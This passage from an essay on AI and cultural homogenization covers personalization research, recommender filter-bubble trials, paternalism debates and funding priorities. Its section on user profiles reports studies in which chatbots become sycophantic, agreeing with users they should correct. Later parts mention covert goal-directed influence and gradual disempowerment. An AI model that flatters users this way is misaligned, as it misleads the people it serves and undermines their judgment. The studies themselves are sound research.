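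The simulation is about scientific problem-solving, and it can show only so much about culture because nearly every simulated community ended up with a single shared approach. Personalization at best slowed this convergence. That may be fine for teams looking for the best treatment, but cultural works such as wedding toasts have no single best version. The personalized AI also had exact information about how well each change would work, and the teams always saw their true results. Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading their findings as an endorsement of personalization, because the model leaves out confirmation bias and polarization.

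The benefits also depend on institutions adapting. Laboratories would have to write down habits they now take for granted so that an AI could account for them. The gains were larger when teams focused their own effort on the decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use a mathematical model that doesn't assume any writing style is best. They show that a shared assistant can pull writers toward one norm, while personalized assistants can keep their styles distinct. Suppose one writer prefers to use a dash in 10% of sentences and another in 50%, and each settles halfway between that preference and their assistant's habit. With a shared assistant, the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If each assistant learns only from its own user, the gap stays at 40. If it learns half from its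 user and half from everyone, the gap settles at about 27. Developers could therefore choose how far to personalize, although nobody has yet fitted this model to real writers.

### Whether recommenders create filter bubbles

In at least one large trial, a real recommender narrowed the range of what individuals consumed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) reports a randomized experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify. Another version of the paper, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, says it covered about 900,000 users in 17 countries. Personalized recommendations increased podcast streams by 29%. They lowered the average diversity of each person's listening by 11.5% but raised the diversity of all listening combined by 6%, so an audit of combined diversity alone would have shown an improvement. If those percentages referred to effective numbers, beta (combined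 diversity divided by average individual diversity) would have risen by about 20%.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that replacing Netflix's recommender with one based on popularity would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse. This is compatible with the Spotify result, since personalization can make viewing more diverse across the whole audience while making each person's viewing less diverse. But the Netflix estimates come from a model of viewers' choices, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

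Research on filter bubbles (feeds that show people only what fits their existing preferences) is unsettled. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, found only two studies that reported no evidence of them, but researchers define the term differently, so this count is weak evidence of how strong the effect is. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) cites one study in which recommenders exposed people to more diverse news than they would have found on their own, and another in which Facebook's filtering reduced exposure to opposing views by 15%.

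Anwar and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users. Recommenders based on past consumption pushed everyone toward hits, which made users more alike and barely changed the range of what each person consumed. That is nearly the reverse of the Spotify result. But the simulation compared recommenders with no recommendations, while everyone in the Spotify trial got recommendations of some kind. Whether a recommender homogenizes or fragments an audience seems to depend on how heavily it relies on popularity and on what it replaces.

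### What a user profile does to a chatbot's answers

Chatbots' answers differ between accounts in substance as well as tone. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, a model with no user information named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. Part of the difference may come from instructions that the apps add for everyone. A comparison with blank accounts could have ruled this out. Some of the variety was error, since people's accounts gave all four possible answers to one medical question.

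Profiles can also make a chatbot too agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students and asked models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong in 30% of its answers. A memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised that share by an estimated 45 percentage points, compared with a rise of 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In a separate test, explanations of policy moved toward students' own politics only when the model could infer them.

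*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on invented users. Putting a paragraph about the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a paragraph about someone else made little difference. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently keep it small.

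*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured tone and substance separately in nine models. Giving a model a user profile generally made its tone more validating and hesitant. The effect on substance depended on the model's role. When giving personal advice, models with a profile questioned the user's view of the problem more often, but in debates they were more open to the user's position. The advice result looks better than the one from the students' chats, perhaps because these profiles contained randomly chosen traits rather than anything a real person had said.

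Excessive agreement matters for culture because it can lower alpha. If a poet mentions that she finds rhyme childish and her assistant agrees from then on, she will rarely see a rhymed poem that might change her mind.

### Personal versions of the same template

Works can differ in their details and still be much the same. A thousand couples could each get a wedding toast with their own names, dog and story of how they met, all built around the same joke about marriage. *APM* (2026) warns of systems that appear personalized but reproduce a generic default style. Asking a model for diversity may not help, because such prompts can change the wording without changing the meaning, according to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025).

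In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) tried to get deeper variety from GPT-4o by giving it personas. In each of 99 separate sessions, the model proposed ten fitness products, which the researchers sorted by field, need met and product type. Without personas, the sessions produced 89 different combinations, compared with 208 from 99 people. When each session had an ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the total rose to 208.

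The personas made sessions differ more from one another, but they also made each session narrower, which that total doesn't show. Each session added 0.88 new categories per idea instead of 1.02. When the model listed short titles and made them more distinct before writing them up, the narrowing disappeared and the total exceeded the human one. Newer models still need this help, since without personas, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were even more alike than GPT-4o's.

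Deng and colleagues sort ideas into categories instead of relying on embeddings. Embeddings place a smart kettlebell close to a smart jump rope, largely because both have sensors, tracking and an app. That closeness is partly justified if the concern is shallow variety, since both products add the same electronics to a familiar object.

An auditor can test for shallow variety by blanking out names, places and other personal details before calculating gamma. If this reduces the effective number for a thousand toasts from 400 to 3, nearly all the variety came from facts the couples supplied.

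### Design choices between sameness and fragmentation

One option is to let communities, rather than individuals, steer a model, so that a choir, a town or a fan forum could set an assistant's style for its members. Suppose nine people form three communities, and each community shares three genres that nobody else has. Alpha is 3, beta is 3 and gamma is 9. If each person had one private genre instead, gamma would still be 9, but alpha would be 1 and beta 9. Community steering lets people talk to others who share their tastes, and it gives a musician more than one listener. Members can also see and dispute a shared setting more easily than a profile hidden in each account. But many people belong to several communities or none, so they need to be able to switch or opt out.

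Collecting feedback from varied groups may also reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined ratings collected from people in five countries to capture diverse values. The answers these people preferred were only 1.5 percentage points more agreeable than the alternatives, compared with 8.6 and 10.6 points in two other datasets. The datasets also contained different conversations, so the choice of raters may not explain the difference.

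A platform could also show everyone some of the same items. If the three listeners with separate genres all spent a fifth of their time on a fourth, shared genre, alpha would rise from 1 to 1.65, beta would fall from 3 to 2.41, and gamma would rise from 3 to 3.97. In a large population, gamma can fall instead. If a thousand people each had a private genre, the same rule would cut gamma from 1,000 to about 414. That loss may be worth accepting to give people something to talk about. The shared items needn't be bland hits. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, recommending the most popular items from every genre to everyone broadened individual diets and gave people more in common. This approach would suit a news service or a public broadcaster.

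Users could set how much unfamiliar material they get. An assistant might draw one book suggestion in five from outside the user's history and let the user raise or lower that share. Anwar and colleagues also simulated a recommender that nudged people with mainstream tastes toward niche items. This increased variety both within and between people, but the simulated users ignored the nudge when it was too strong. Letting people choose avoids forcing one level on everyone, but few may change the setting, so the default needs to include some unfamiliar material.

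Limits on inferred preferences would stop a passing remark from shaping everything a person sees. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.6% followed a user's command, while the system extracted the rest automatically. An assistant could ask before storing a preference and let stored preferences expire. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) suggests different modes for different tasks, so a profile could influence a playlist but not an explanation of climate policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest summarizing profiles differently or leaving them out when a user may need correcting.

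These limits are probably the best place to start, because a developer can add them without retraining a model or deciding what everyone should share. But in *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), removing identifying information from profiles largely preserved the content of the text but made it sound less like the person. A user who wants an assistant to write in her voice could still choose to give it samples of her writing.

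## Deciding who may set goals for cultural diversity

If an assistant draws one book suggestion in five from outside a reader's history, someone decided that this was a good share. Most remedies for cultural drift involve a similar decision about what other people should see. Critics can fairly ask who is entitled to make that decision, and whether engineering diversity is paternalistic.

### The paternalism charge

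The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because they believe it will benefit that person. Applied to culture, the charge has four premises:

1. Engineering diversity interferes with people's choices about what to read, watch and hear.
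2. It does so without their consent.
3. It does so only for their own good.
4. Interfering with competent adults in this way is wrong.

Premise 4 has a long history. Dworkin's original essay, also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that self-protection is the only ground for interfering with someone's liberty. Mill made an exception for children, which is one reason rules for minors are easier to defend. The other premises depend on the remedy.

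| Remedy | Interferes with users' choices? | Without their consent? | Only for their own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default of one unfamiliar suggestion in five, which users can change | Barely | Partly, since many never look at the setting | Often |
| A hidden ranking term that promotes unfamiliar work | Possibly | Yes | Depends on the platform's motive |
| A quota for local works in a catalogue | Only if the service drops other works | Yes, for most individuals | Rarely |
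| A ban on AI-written novels | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reason |

The default is what Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call a nudge. It makes some choices more likely without removing any or making them expensive or difficult. Dworkin doubts that many nudges interfere with liberty at all. Some critics still object that defaults exploit people's tendency to leave settings alone.

Users can't consent to a ranking term they don't know about. Dworkin discusses the idea that a hidden influence limits people's autonomy if learning about it would lead them to reject it and it would then stop working. A platform could check whether users would reject the term by telling a random sample of them about it and offering to turn it off.

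A quota mainly restricts the service, but it can still be paternalistic, just as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Lawmakers usually also want to support local artists, though, so premise 3 tends to fail. A ban on AI-written novels is paternalistic if it aims to protect readers from bland prose, but not if it aims to protect novelists' incomes. In that case, it may be unjust for other reasons.

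A remedy is also easier to justify when it helps people get what they already want. A reader who wants to discover new authors but keeps clicking on familiar ones may welcome a default that recommends more variety. Pushing variety on a reader who is happy with one genre is harder to justify, because it treats her aims as mistaken.

### Diversity as a shared good

A couple whose wedding toast resembles thousands of others lose very little. Most of the loss falls on other people, who would otherwise have heard more varied toasts. Someone who promotes variety may therefore not be trying to benefit the couple, in which case premise 3 fails.

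In his essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made an influential argument that the state may subsidize art as long as it protects the range of possibilities and doesn't promote particular content. He rejected subsidies based on the idea that some ways of life are better than others. As The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) explains, he thought that culture, like a shared language, can become richer or poorer, and that it benefits even people who never visit a gallery. In his view, each generation inherits this structure and owes it to the next to leave it at least as rich.

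Hume (2024) argues in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* that art helps people understand lives unlike their own, so even people who ignore art benefit when their neighbors understand them better. The philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that galleries and opera houses can charge for entry, so what they provide isn't a public good like clean air. Hume replies that train passengers also pay for a private benefit, yet subsidizing trains can give everyone cleaner air.

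Harry Brighouse, another philosopher, raises a more difficult objection, which is that taxpayers can reasonably doubt the benefit will ever come because nobody can say in advance which grants will enrich a culture. Hume answers that people also suspect favoritism in road building, but governments may still build roads if they can credibly explain the public benefit.

Measurement could make such an account more credible. A platform could announce that it wants to raise the effective number of works people watch, test a new ranking in randomly chosen regions, and drop the ranking if the number doesn't rise. But someone still has to decide what to count. A measure that counts differences in plot but not in dialect would favor novelists over dialect poets, so it would still promote particular content.

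The argument also supports only taxes that pay for art people can ignore, whereas a ranking term takes up their attention. If the term fills 5% of an hour's daily viewing with unfamiliar work, each viewer spends three minutes a day on that work.

Ronald Dworkin might have objected to that. In a later book, quoted in *Dworkin's Perfectionism* (Fleming and McClain, 2015), he wrote that a society's ethical environment should form "organically by the decisions of millions of people", not by majorities imposing their choices. Fleming and McClain add that he let governments encourage responsible choices without coercing the final decision. A default that users can change would fit that view better than a fixed ranking term.

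### Why no ranking is neutral

Sunstein and Thaler argue that any way of presenting options makes people more likely to pick some of them, so someone has to decide how to present them. A feed ranked by watch time favors whatever holds attention, and a chronological feed favors people who post often. Adding a diversity term to the ranking changes how the feed steers users.

This argument is a good defense of defaults and disclosed ranking terms. It doesn't justify a ban, because a platform has to put its posts in some order but nobody has to ban anything. It also can't show which kind of steering is best.

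*Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) describes three democratic reasons for showing people more varied material, and each implies a different design. In a feed about rising rents, a designer who values individual choice would give readers more options and better controls. One who values public debate would show landlords and tenants answering each other. One who wants to challenge the powerful would promote tenants whom the mainstream press ignores. An instruction to "increase diversity" doesn't specify which of these to build.

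Public approval is an unreliable guide too. In experiments that Gerald Dworkin cites, people on the left mostly supported nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when the aims were conservative, while people on the right did the reverse. Pollsters should therefore ask people whether they would accept a diversity nudge if their opponents chose what it promoted.

Helberger (2011) writes in *Diversity by design* that European human rights law can require governments to create conditions in which people can exercise freedom of expression, which includes benefiting from diverse media. But she thinks that dictating search results would very probably be unconstitutional, that governments probably shouldn't decide what counts as diverse enough, and that users should make the final choice. A government could perhaps require a recommender to offer a diversity setting but let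 others decide what the setting promotes.

### Preferences that AI has shaped

The charge of paternalism assumes that people's choices show what they want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If chatbots had taught a generation to find rhyme childish, we couldn't tell whether those people had lost anything from a survey showing that few of them wanted rhyme.

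Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations can't be enough, because they depend on people recognizing the change as a loss. But this reasoning could justify any interference, since a censor could dismiss every objection as further evidence that AI had taken over the objector's thinking. All tastes also have outside sources, such as parents and schools, so outside influence alone doesn't make a preference worthless.

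*The Case for Contamination* (Appiah, 2006) gives strong reasons for trusting people's judgment. It describes Sipho, a Zulu student who watched the American soap opera *Days of Our Lives* and decided that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend, but rejected the idea of sending elderly relatives to a home. Appiah concludes that audiences aren't dupes and that treating them as blank slates is condescending.

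Appiah questions what cultural preservation would protect. The textiles most people think of as traditional West African cloth arrived in the 19th century with Javanese batiks sold by the Dutch. He values variety because it gives people options, so he opposes "trapping people within differences they long to escape". But he is happy for the Welsh arts council to finance festivals of Welsh bards, and he accepts that people have a real problem if they want to keep a custom but can't afford to.

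By this standard, a public Romansh assistant is a good remedy because it gives Romansh speakers another option. A rule that their assistants must answer in Romansh would prevent them from choosing answers in another language.

Appiah's evidence comes from television, which shows everyone the same episode and can't answer a skeptical viewer. A chatbot can tailor its arguments to each person. But the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income barely moved opinion, so there is little reason yet to assume AI has made people's preferences worthless as evidence.

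A fairer way to use the point about shaped preferences is to test it. Researchers could tell readers how an assistant may have influenced their taste, give a randomly chosen group a more varied assistant for several months, and then let everyone choose between the two. If most people who had tried both still preferred the original, designers should accept their choice.

### The risk of putting the state in charge

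Even a well-justified goal can give too much power to whoever enforces it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to correct another can shift the burden. If the state protects people from harmful AI-driven culture by deciding what expression is acceptable, it gains unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world, which could weaken the democratic accountability meant to keep it in check.

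Suppose a ministry can adjust how every large feed ranks content and uses this power to promote folk music. A later minister could use the same power to demote critics, and many voters would rely on those feeds to learn about it. Giving voters more power over the ministry helps, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it also leaves the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. If AI has changed what voters value, their votes will change the rules to match.

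The danger depends on what the state controls. A law that lets researchers inspect rankings gives officials little say over culture. Arts grants give them more, and control of a ranking term gives them more still. Governments should therefore try the less powerful tools first, even if a ranking term would work faster.

### Sahoo's index and citizen assemblies

In June 2026, Sahoo proposed a way to govern AI's effect on culture without leaving the goals to officials or companies. The proposal starts with an index of human cultural influence, a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1. The values here are invented.

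| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of attention that goes to works AI didn't generate | 0.70 |
| Selection | Share of curation decisions with meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | 0.20 |
| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with other people instead of AI | 0.90 |
| Diversity | Shannon entropy of AI-made culture divided by that of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.80 |

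With equal weights, the index is 0.65. Companies whose AI systems have a large cultural reach would have to report the systems' effect on each score every quarter and keep the diversity score above a minimum. If any score fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would bear the burden of proof.

The diversity minimum is weaker than it looks because it compares entropies, which rise with the logarithm of the effective number of kinds. If people write 100 equally common kinds of story, AI could score 0.8 with only about 40. If human writing then narrowed to 50 kinds, AI would need only about 23. Sahoo recognizes that a shrinking human baseline would require a new minimum. Dividing effective numbers instead of entropies would make a minimum of 0.8 require 80 kinds when people write 100.

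The 12-month rule could also miss slow drift. A score that fell by 4 points a year would never trigger the rule's 5-point threshold but would lose 40 points in a decade. The participation score would rely partly on logging how people use their devices. Sahoo wants the assemblies to set privacy protections, but the data would still show who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend.

Permanent citizen assemblies would set the weights, minimums and triggers. Organizers would choose members by lottery, with guaranteed places for Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalized communities. Independent experts would advise the assemblies. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions, although courts could review them for violations of fundamental rights.

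A lottery makes it harder for a ministry or company to choose friendly members, but someone must still decide which communities get places. Sahoo would allocate places by "cultural stake" instead of by number of voters, but there is no agreed way to measure stake. Sipho and a Zulu elder might disagree about how a son should speak to his father, and a single Zulu seat couldn't represent both. Sahoo admits that the process could freeze changing and contested identities, or that organized groups could capture it. Regular renewal and rotating membership reduce these risks but don't remove them.

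Each assembly would work on its area of culture in 18-month cycles, and developers can release several new models in that time. Sahoo would therefore require approval before anyone releases a new class of cultural application. The paper proves that an unapproved class can't disempower anyone during the review, but only because nobody can use it, which also means nobody gets its benefits. It is also unclear what counts as a new class, since a general chatbot can become a companion when a lonely user starts treating it as one.

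Requiring approval before release would be especially risky for free expression. If a new kind of storytelling tool needs approval of its cultural values, the assembly is deciding in advance what people may use to write. Large companies can wait and argue their case, but a poetry society with its own model may give up. Review would be easier to defend if the assembly covered only large services and checked for specific harms, such as deception, rather than incompatibility with a community's values.

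Sahoo would let communities opt out of rules that conflict with their values, but individuals need to be able to opt out too. An assembly might decide that companion chatbots should refer users with family quarrels to an elder. That could suit many families, but it could also leave a woman without outside advice when her elders want to force her into marriage.

The assemblies also face the problem they are meant to solve, because if AI has already shaped what people value, it has shaped the members too. Sahoo wants the assemblies to act before that happens, but more than a billion people already use chatbots. If members knowingly choose more AI in their culture, Sahoo thinks the system must respect their decision, even if the index falls.

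The assemblies would be more useful with a narrower job, such as deciding which kinds of variety an audit should count or choosing the default for a public broadcaster's recommender. These choices need public judgment, and a bad decision would be easier to undo than a ban.

### Conditions for a legitimate remedy

A remedy should be **disclosed**. Users should be able to find out that it exists, what it is for and how it works. Disclosure need not make a remedy less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that Gerald Dworkin cites, a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. But disclosure alone isn't enough, since a government could announce that it was going to use subliminal messages.

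A remedy should be reversible. Users should be able to switch it off, and the rule behind it should expire unless someone makes a fresh case for it. Switching it off may not undo its effects. For example, X users kept following activists they had found through the ranked feed after it was switched off. A trial in a few regions is therefore safer than an immediate national launch. Doing nothing can also cause permanent losses, especially if a language loses its last fluent speakers, so concern for reversibility can be a reason to act early.

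A diversity goal should be open to challenge. A musician whose songs lose their audience should be able to see the evidence and appeal to someone independent of both the platform and the ministry. The body that sets the goal shouldn't also operate the ranking or judge the results.

The people affected by a cultural diversity goal should set it. This is easiest when the goal covers only one reader's feed or an assistant that a choir shares. For a national catalogue, audiences and artists should take part in the decision, including people who disagree with their own community's leaders. Involving everyone affected is hardest for a worldwide service, because a change that one country demands can alter what artists elsewhere find worth making.

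A default that users can change can meet all four conditions. A diversity term in a ranking can meet them if the platform publishes it and lets users turn it off. A quota meets them best if it adds works without removing others and expires unless lawmakers renew it. Individual users cannot opt out of a ban, so it needs a stronger justification than variety, such as preventing fraud.

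## Ranking the drivers by tractability and neglectedness

No funder or regulator can work on everything at once, so a legitimate remedy can still be a poor use of money. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, choose between problems by asking how much good solving a problem would do (*importance*), how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve (*tractability*), and how little effort already goes into it (*neglectedness*).

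### How the three factors multiply

EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 for a grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form, which the careers organization 80,000 Hours adopted:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

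Suppose a problem receives $5 million a year, and solving 1% of it would do 1,000 units of good. An extra $50,000 is a 1% increase in funding. If that solves 0.1% of the problem, it does 100 units of good, or 0.002 units per dollar. If the problem already received $500 million a year and was equally tractable, the same $50,000 would be a 0.01% increase and do only 1 unit of good.

The method helps only when the effect of an extra dollar is hard to estimate directly, because anyone who knows all three ratios already knows that effect. A funder who knows what 10,000 Romansh examples cost and how much they improve a model doesn't need to know how neglected Romansh is. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. People may also neglect a problem because they can't do much about it.

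Neglectedness matters because the first efforts on a problem usually achieve the most. With recommenders, early efforts may achieve less than later ones, because creators may not respond to a new ranking until it covers a whole platform. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with *leverage*, which describes how existing work changes the value of further work and can account for such cases.

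The ranking also depends on how broadly someone defines each problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "chatbots write similar wedding toasts" will look more promising than "firms profit from attention", partly because it is a much smaller problem.

A remedy can also be tractable even when the driver it targets isn't. A couple can ask a chatbot for five toasts in seconds and get real variety. But if one couple in fifty does this, and it removes 90% of the sameness for them, it removes only 1.8% of the sameness overall. Similarly, a legislature could give everyone an off switch for autoplay without reducing firms' incentive to hold people's attention.

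### Comparing the remedies

| Driver | Matched remedy | Evidence | Cost | Time to effect | Who resists | If another driver is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quirks | Training and prompting for variety | Good in experiments, untested on a whole culture | Low for prompts, higher for training | Days for prompts, months or more for training | Developers who would need a second model | Feeds still show everyone the same few works |
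| Blind selection | New ranking goals, more exposure for small producers, human training data | Feed trials mostly measured politics | Moderate, but needs platforms' cooperation | Months for feeds, years for training data | Platforms and makers of current hits | A firm that profits from sameness finds another way to promote it |
| Commercial pressure | Rules on ranking and design, non-profit services | Clear incentives, but no measured effect on culture | High | Years | Platforms, advertisers and some creators | Chatbots without ads still write the same toast |
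| Goal-directed influence | Audits, published specifications, alignment training | Good for some planted aims and misbehavior, little on taste | Low for simple audits, high for internal ones | Days to fix a known slant, years for new rules | Whoever has the aim | Auditors find no hidden aim and the drift continues |

The last column shows why diagnosis is worth paying for. Suppose a foundation has €2 million and a 40% chance of guessing the right driver. On average, €0.8 million would go to a remedy that fits. If it first spends €200,000 on experiments that raise the chance to 80%, that average rises to €1.44 million, even though only €1.8 million is left for remedies. Diagnosis is less valuable when the remedy takes little effort to try. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot's toasts are bland can ask it for more options.

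### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses to gradual disempowerment into four groups. The responses are meant to keep people influential in the economy, culture and the state, so the groups don't correspond to the four drivers of cultural drift.

The first group of proposals is measurement. For culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking how much of the most widely consumed content is made by people, how common and deep relationships with AI are, and how culture passes from person to person as AI spreads. It also proposes testing whether leading models can sway people emotionally or invent new ideologies. Measurement would help with every driver, because without a baseline we can't tell whether a remedy is working.

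The second group limits AI's influence by requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, or establishing norms against overly autonomous AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. A story site that bans AI tools could lose its writers to a rival that allows them.

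That reasoning counts heavily against bans, but less against remedies that developers benefit from adopting. For example, a developer has no reason to cheat on a training method that makes its chatbot both more varied and more helpful. A stopgap can also be worthwhile if it prevents a permanent loss, such as the death of a language, before a better remedy arrives.

The third group strengthens human influence directly. It includes faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. In culture, a delegate might negotiate with a recommender system on a reader's behalf, though if it had the usual AI tastes, it would bring the quirks it shares with other AIs into the negotiation.

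The fourth, "ecosystem alignment", is research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human values. It is the only one of the four aimed at all the drivers together, and it is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Counting the effort

Hardly anyone seems to work full time on AI-driven cultural drift itself. The closest problem that has been assessed is gradual disempowerment, and culture is only part of the research on it. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) places gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities", which are more speculative issues that could become critical. In its "exploratory" profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours says the best interventions are unclear, guesses that more research would help most, and names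 four organizations where people might do it. One of them, Coefficient Giving, is also 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens work on many other risks.

Effort on each driver is harder to count because much of it has another purpose.

| Driver | Visible effort | What the count can mislead about |
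|---|---|---|
| Shared quirks | At least five methods for more varied output since 2025, but no EU duty to measure variety | Developers may do far more work than they publish |
| Blind selection | Three feed studies with over 11,000 people, and almost 50 requests for platforms' internal data by May 2026, none yet successful | The studies didn't test cultural variety, and many requests may concern other risks |
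| Commercial pressure | Three rounds of EU preliminary findings in 2026, two EU bills, and laws in New York and California | Most of this concerns addiction or children |
| Goal-directed influence | About 1,000 people in alignment and control | Few of them probably study culture |

The five methods are verbalized sampling, DARLING, spectrum tuning, annotation-anchored training and fine-tuning on varied human answers. Public AI projects add funding but don't necessarily increase variety. For example, GPT-NL and OpenEuroLLM together have about €51 million, most of which pays for building ordinary models.

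Commercial pressure is the least neglected driver by this count, and blind selection is probably the most neglected. Regulators have a reason to pursue a firm that designs an addictive feed. But when models pick up one another's habits through training data, no firm intended the result and no agency is responsible for preventing it.

Papers, laws and staff can't be counted as equal units of effort, though. One enforcement case that changes TikTok's ranking could have more effect than fifty papers, and an unenforced law could have less effect than a single paper. 80,000 Hours is also reluctant to call any problem extremely neglected. Unless it has done a comprehensive search, it assumes that even an obscure problem already receives at least $1 million a year.

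### An invented scoring

The ranges below are made up, and the units of good have no meaning outside the table. For goal-directed influence, the good done is 1,000 units multiplied by the chance, from 1% to 20%, that a serious attempt to steer culture would otherwise succeed.

| Driver | Good from solving it | Share solved by doubling effort | Current yearly effort | Good per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
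| Shared quirks | 10–20 | 10–20% | $10–20 million | 0.05–0.4 |
| Blind selection | 20–40 | 2–10% | $2–10 million | 0.04–2 |
| Commercial pressure | 30–60 | 1–5% | $50–200 million | 0.0015–0.06 |
| Goal-directed influence | 10–200 | 1–5% | $20–50 million | 0.002–0.5 |

Each score in the last column is the product of the first two figures divided by the third. The ranges overlap so much that any driver could come first, although commercial pressure would do so only if nearly every assumption favored it. With each assumption at the midpoint of its range, blind selection scores 0.30, shared quirks 0.15, goal-directed influence 0.09 and commercial pressure 0.01.

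Whether blind selection or shared quirks ranks first depends mostly on how tractable blind selection is. With every other estimate at its midpoint, blind selection ranks first if doubling the effort would solve more than 3% of the problem. We don't know whether it would, because nobody has changed a ranking across a whole platform and measured what people then made. A trial that settled this would be more useful than more careful guesses at the other numbers.

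Goal-directed influence overtakes shared quirks if the chance of a successful attempt exceeds 17.5%, and overtakes blind selection if that chance exceeds 35%.

An accounting mistake can make commercial pressure rank too high. If only $5 million of the $125 million spent on it is aimed at culture, entering $5 million as the effort and leaving tractability at 3% gives a score of 0.27, almost level with blind selection. But doubling $5 million adds only $5 million, which would solve 0.12% of the problem at the original rate of 3% per $125 million. Using 0.12% as the tractability returns the score to 0.01. 80,000 Hours likewise says that anyone who leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness has to allow for it in tractability.

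### Where to start

The case for starting with **shared quirks** is that a few developers supply most of the chatbots people use. One change to a popular model's training could reach hundreds of millions of people, who wouldn't have to learn anything or change a setting. Methods for reducing these quirks exist, and some of them improve the scores developers compete on. The main objection is that even if chatbots' output became more varied, feeds could still promote only a few kinds of work. Developers might also adopt the same recipe for variety and create new shared quirks.

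Reducing **commercial pressure** could help with three other drivers, because a firm's business model influences how it ranks posts, whether it pays for a second, more varied model, and whether it sells influence to a campaign. But this would take years against well-funded opponents, and it wouldn't remove quirks that come from training data. Even if solving commercial pressure also solved half of shared quirks and half of blind selection, its midpoint score in the table would rise only from 0.011 to 0.016.

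**Blind selection** can narrow culture without new data or a profit motive. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), by a computer scientist who studies creativity, describes an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau. AI systems repeatedly described images and generated new ones from the descriptions. The images converged on bland stock scenes, although the models were not retrained. Small losses in each round are enough to cause this. If each round keeps an unusual detail 90% of the time, only about 12% of such details survive 20 rounds.

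Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, argues that personalization is making places and works more alike through a similar loop, in which recommenders predict what people want, show them more of it, record what they pick and update. Leek draws on data about London shopping streets, hit songs and films.

Both arguments have weaknesses. Most people don't ask AI to redescribe its own pictures endlessly, as the Fortune article admits, and the loop may only amplify a quirk that better training could remove. Leek's shopping streets could also have converged because of rents or chain stores. In the large Spotify trial, personalized recommendations made listening more varied across the whole audience. Leek thinks an easy intervention exists, but platforms control the rankings, and nobody has shown that new rankings change what people create.

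The best reason to rank **goal-directed influence** first is that it could be the worst of the four drivers and the hardest to reverse. Unlike a quirk, it has people behind it who can resist correction. A government that controls a country's chatbots can also suppress the research that would expose its influence, so safeguards need to exist before it gains that control. 80,000 Hours makes a related argument about people using AI to seize power. It thinks this problem might deserve more new workers than AI takeover because so few people work on it, although it isn't sure how likely or severe the risk is.

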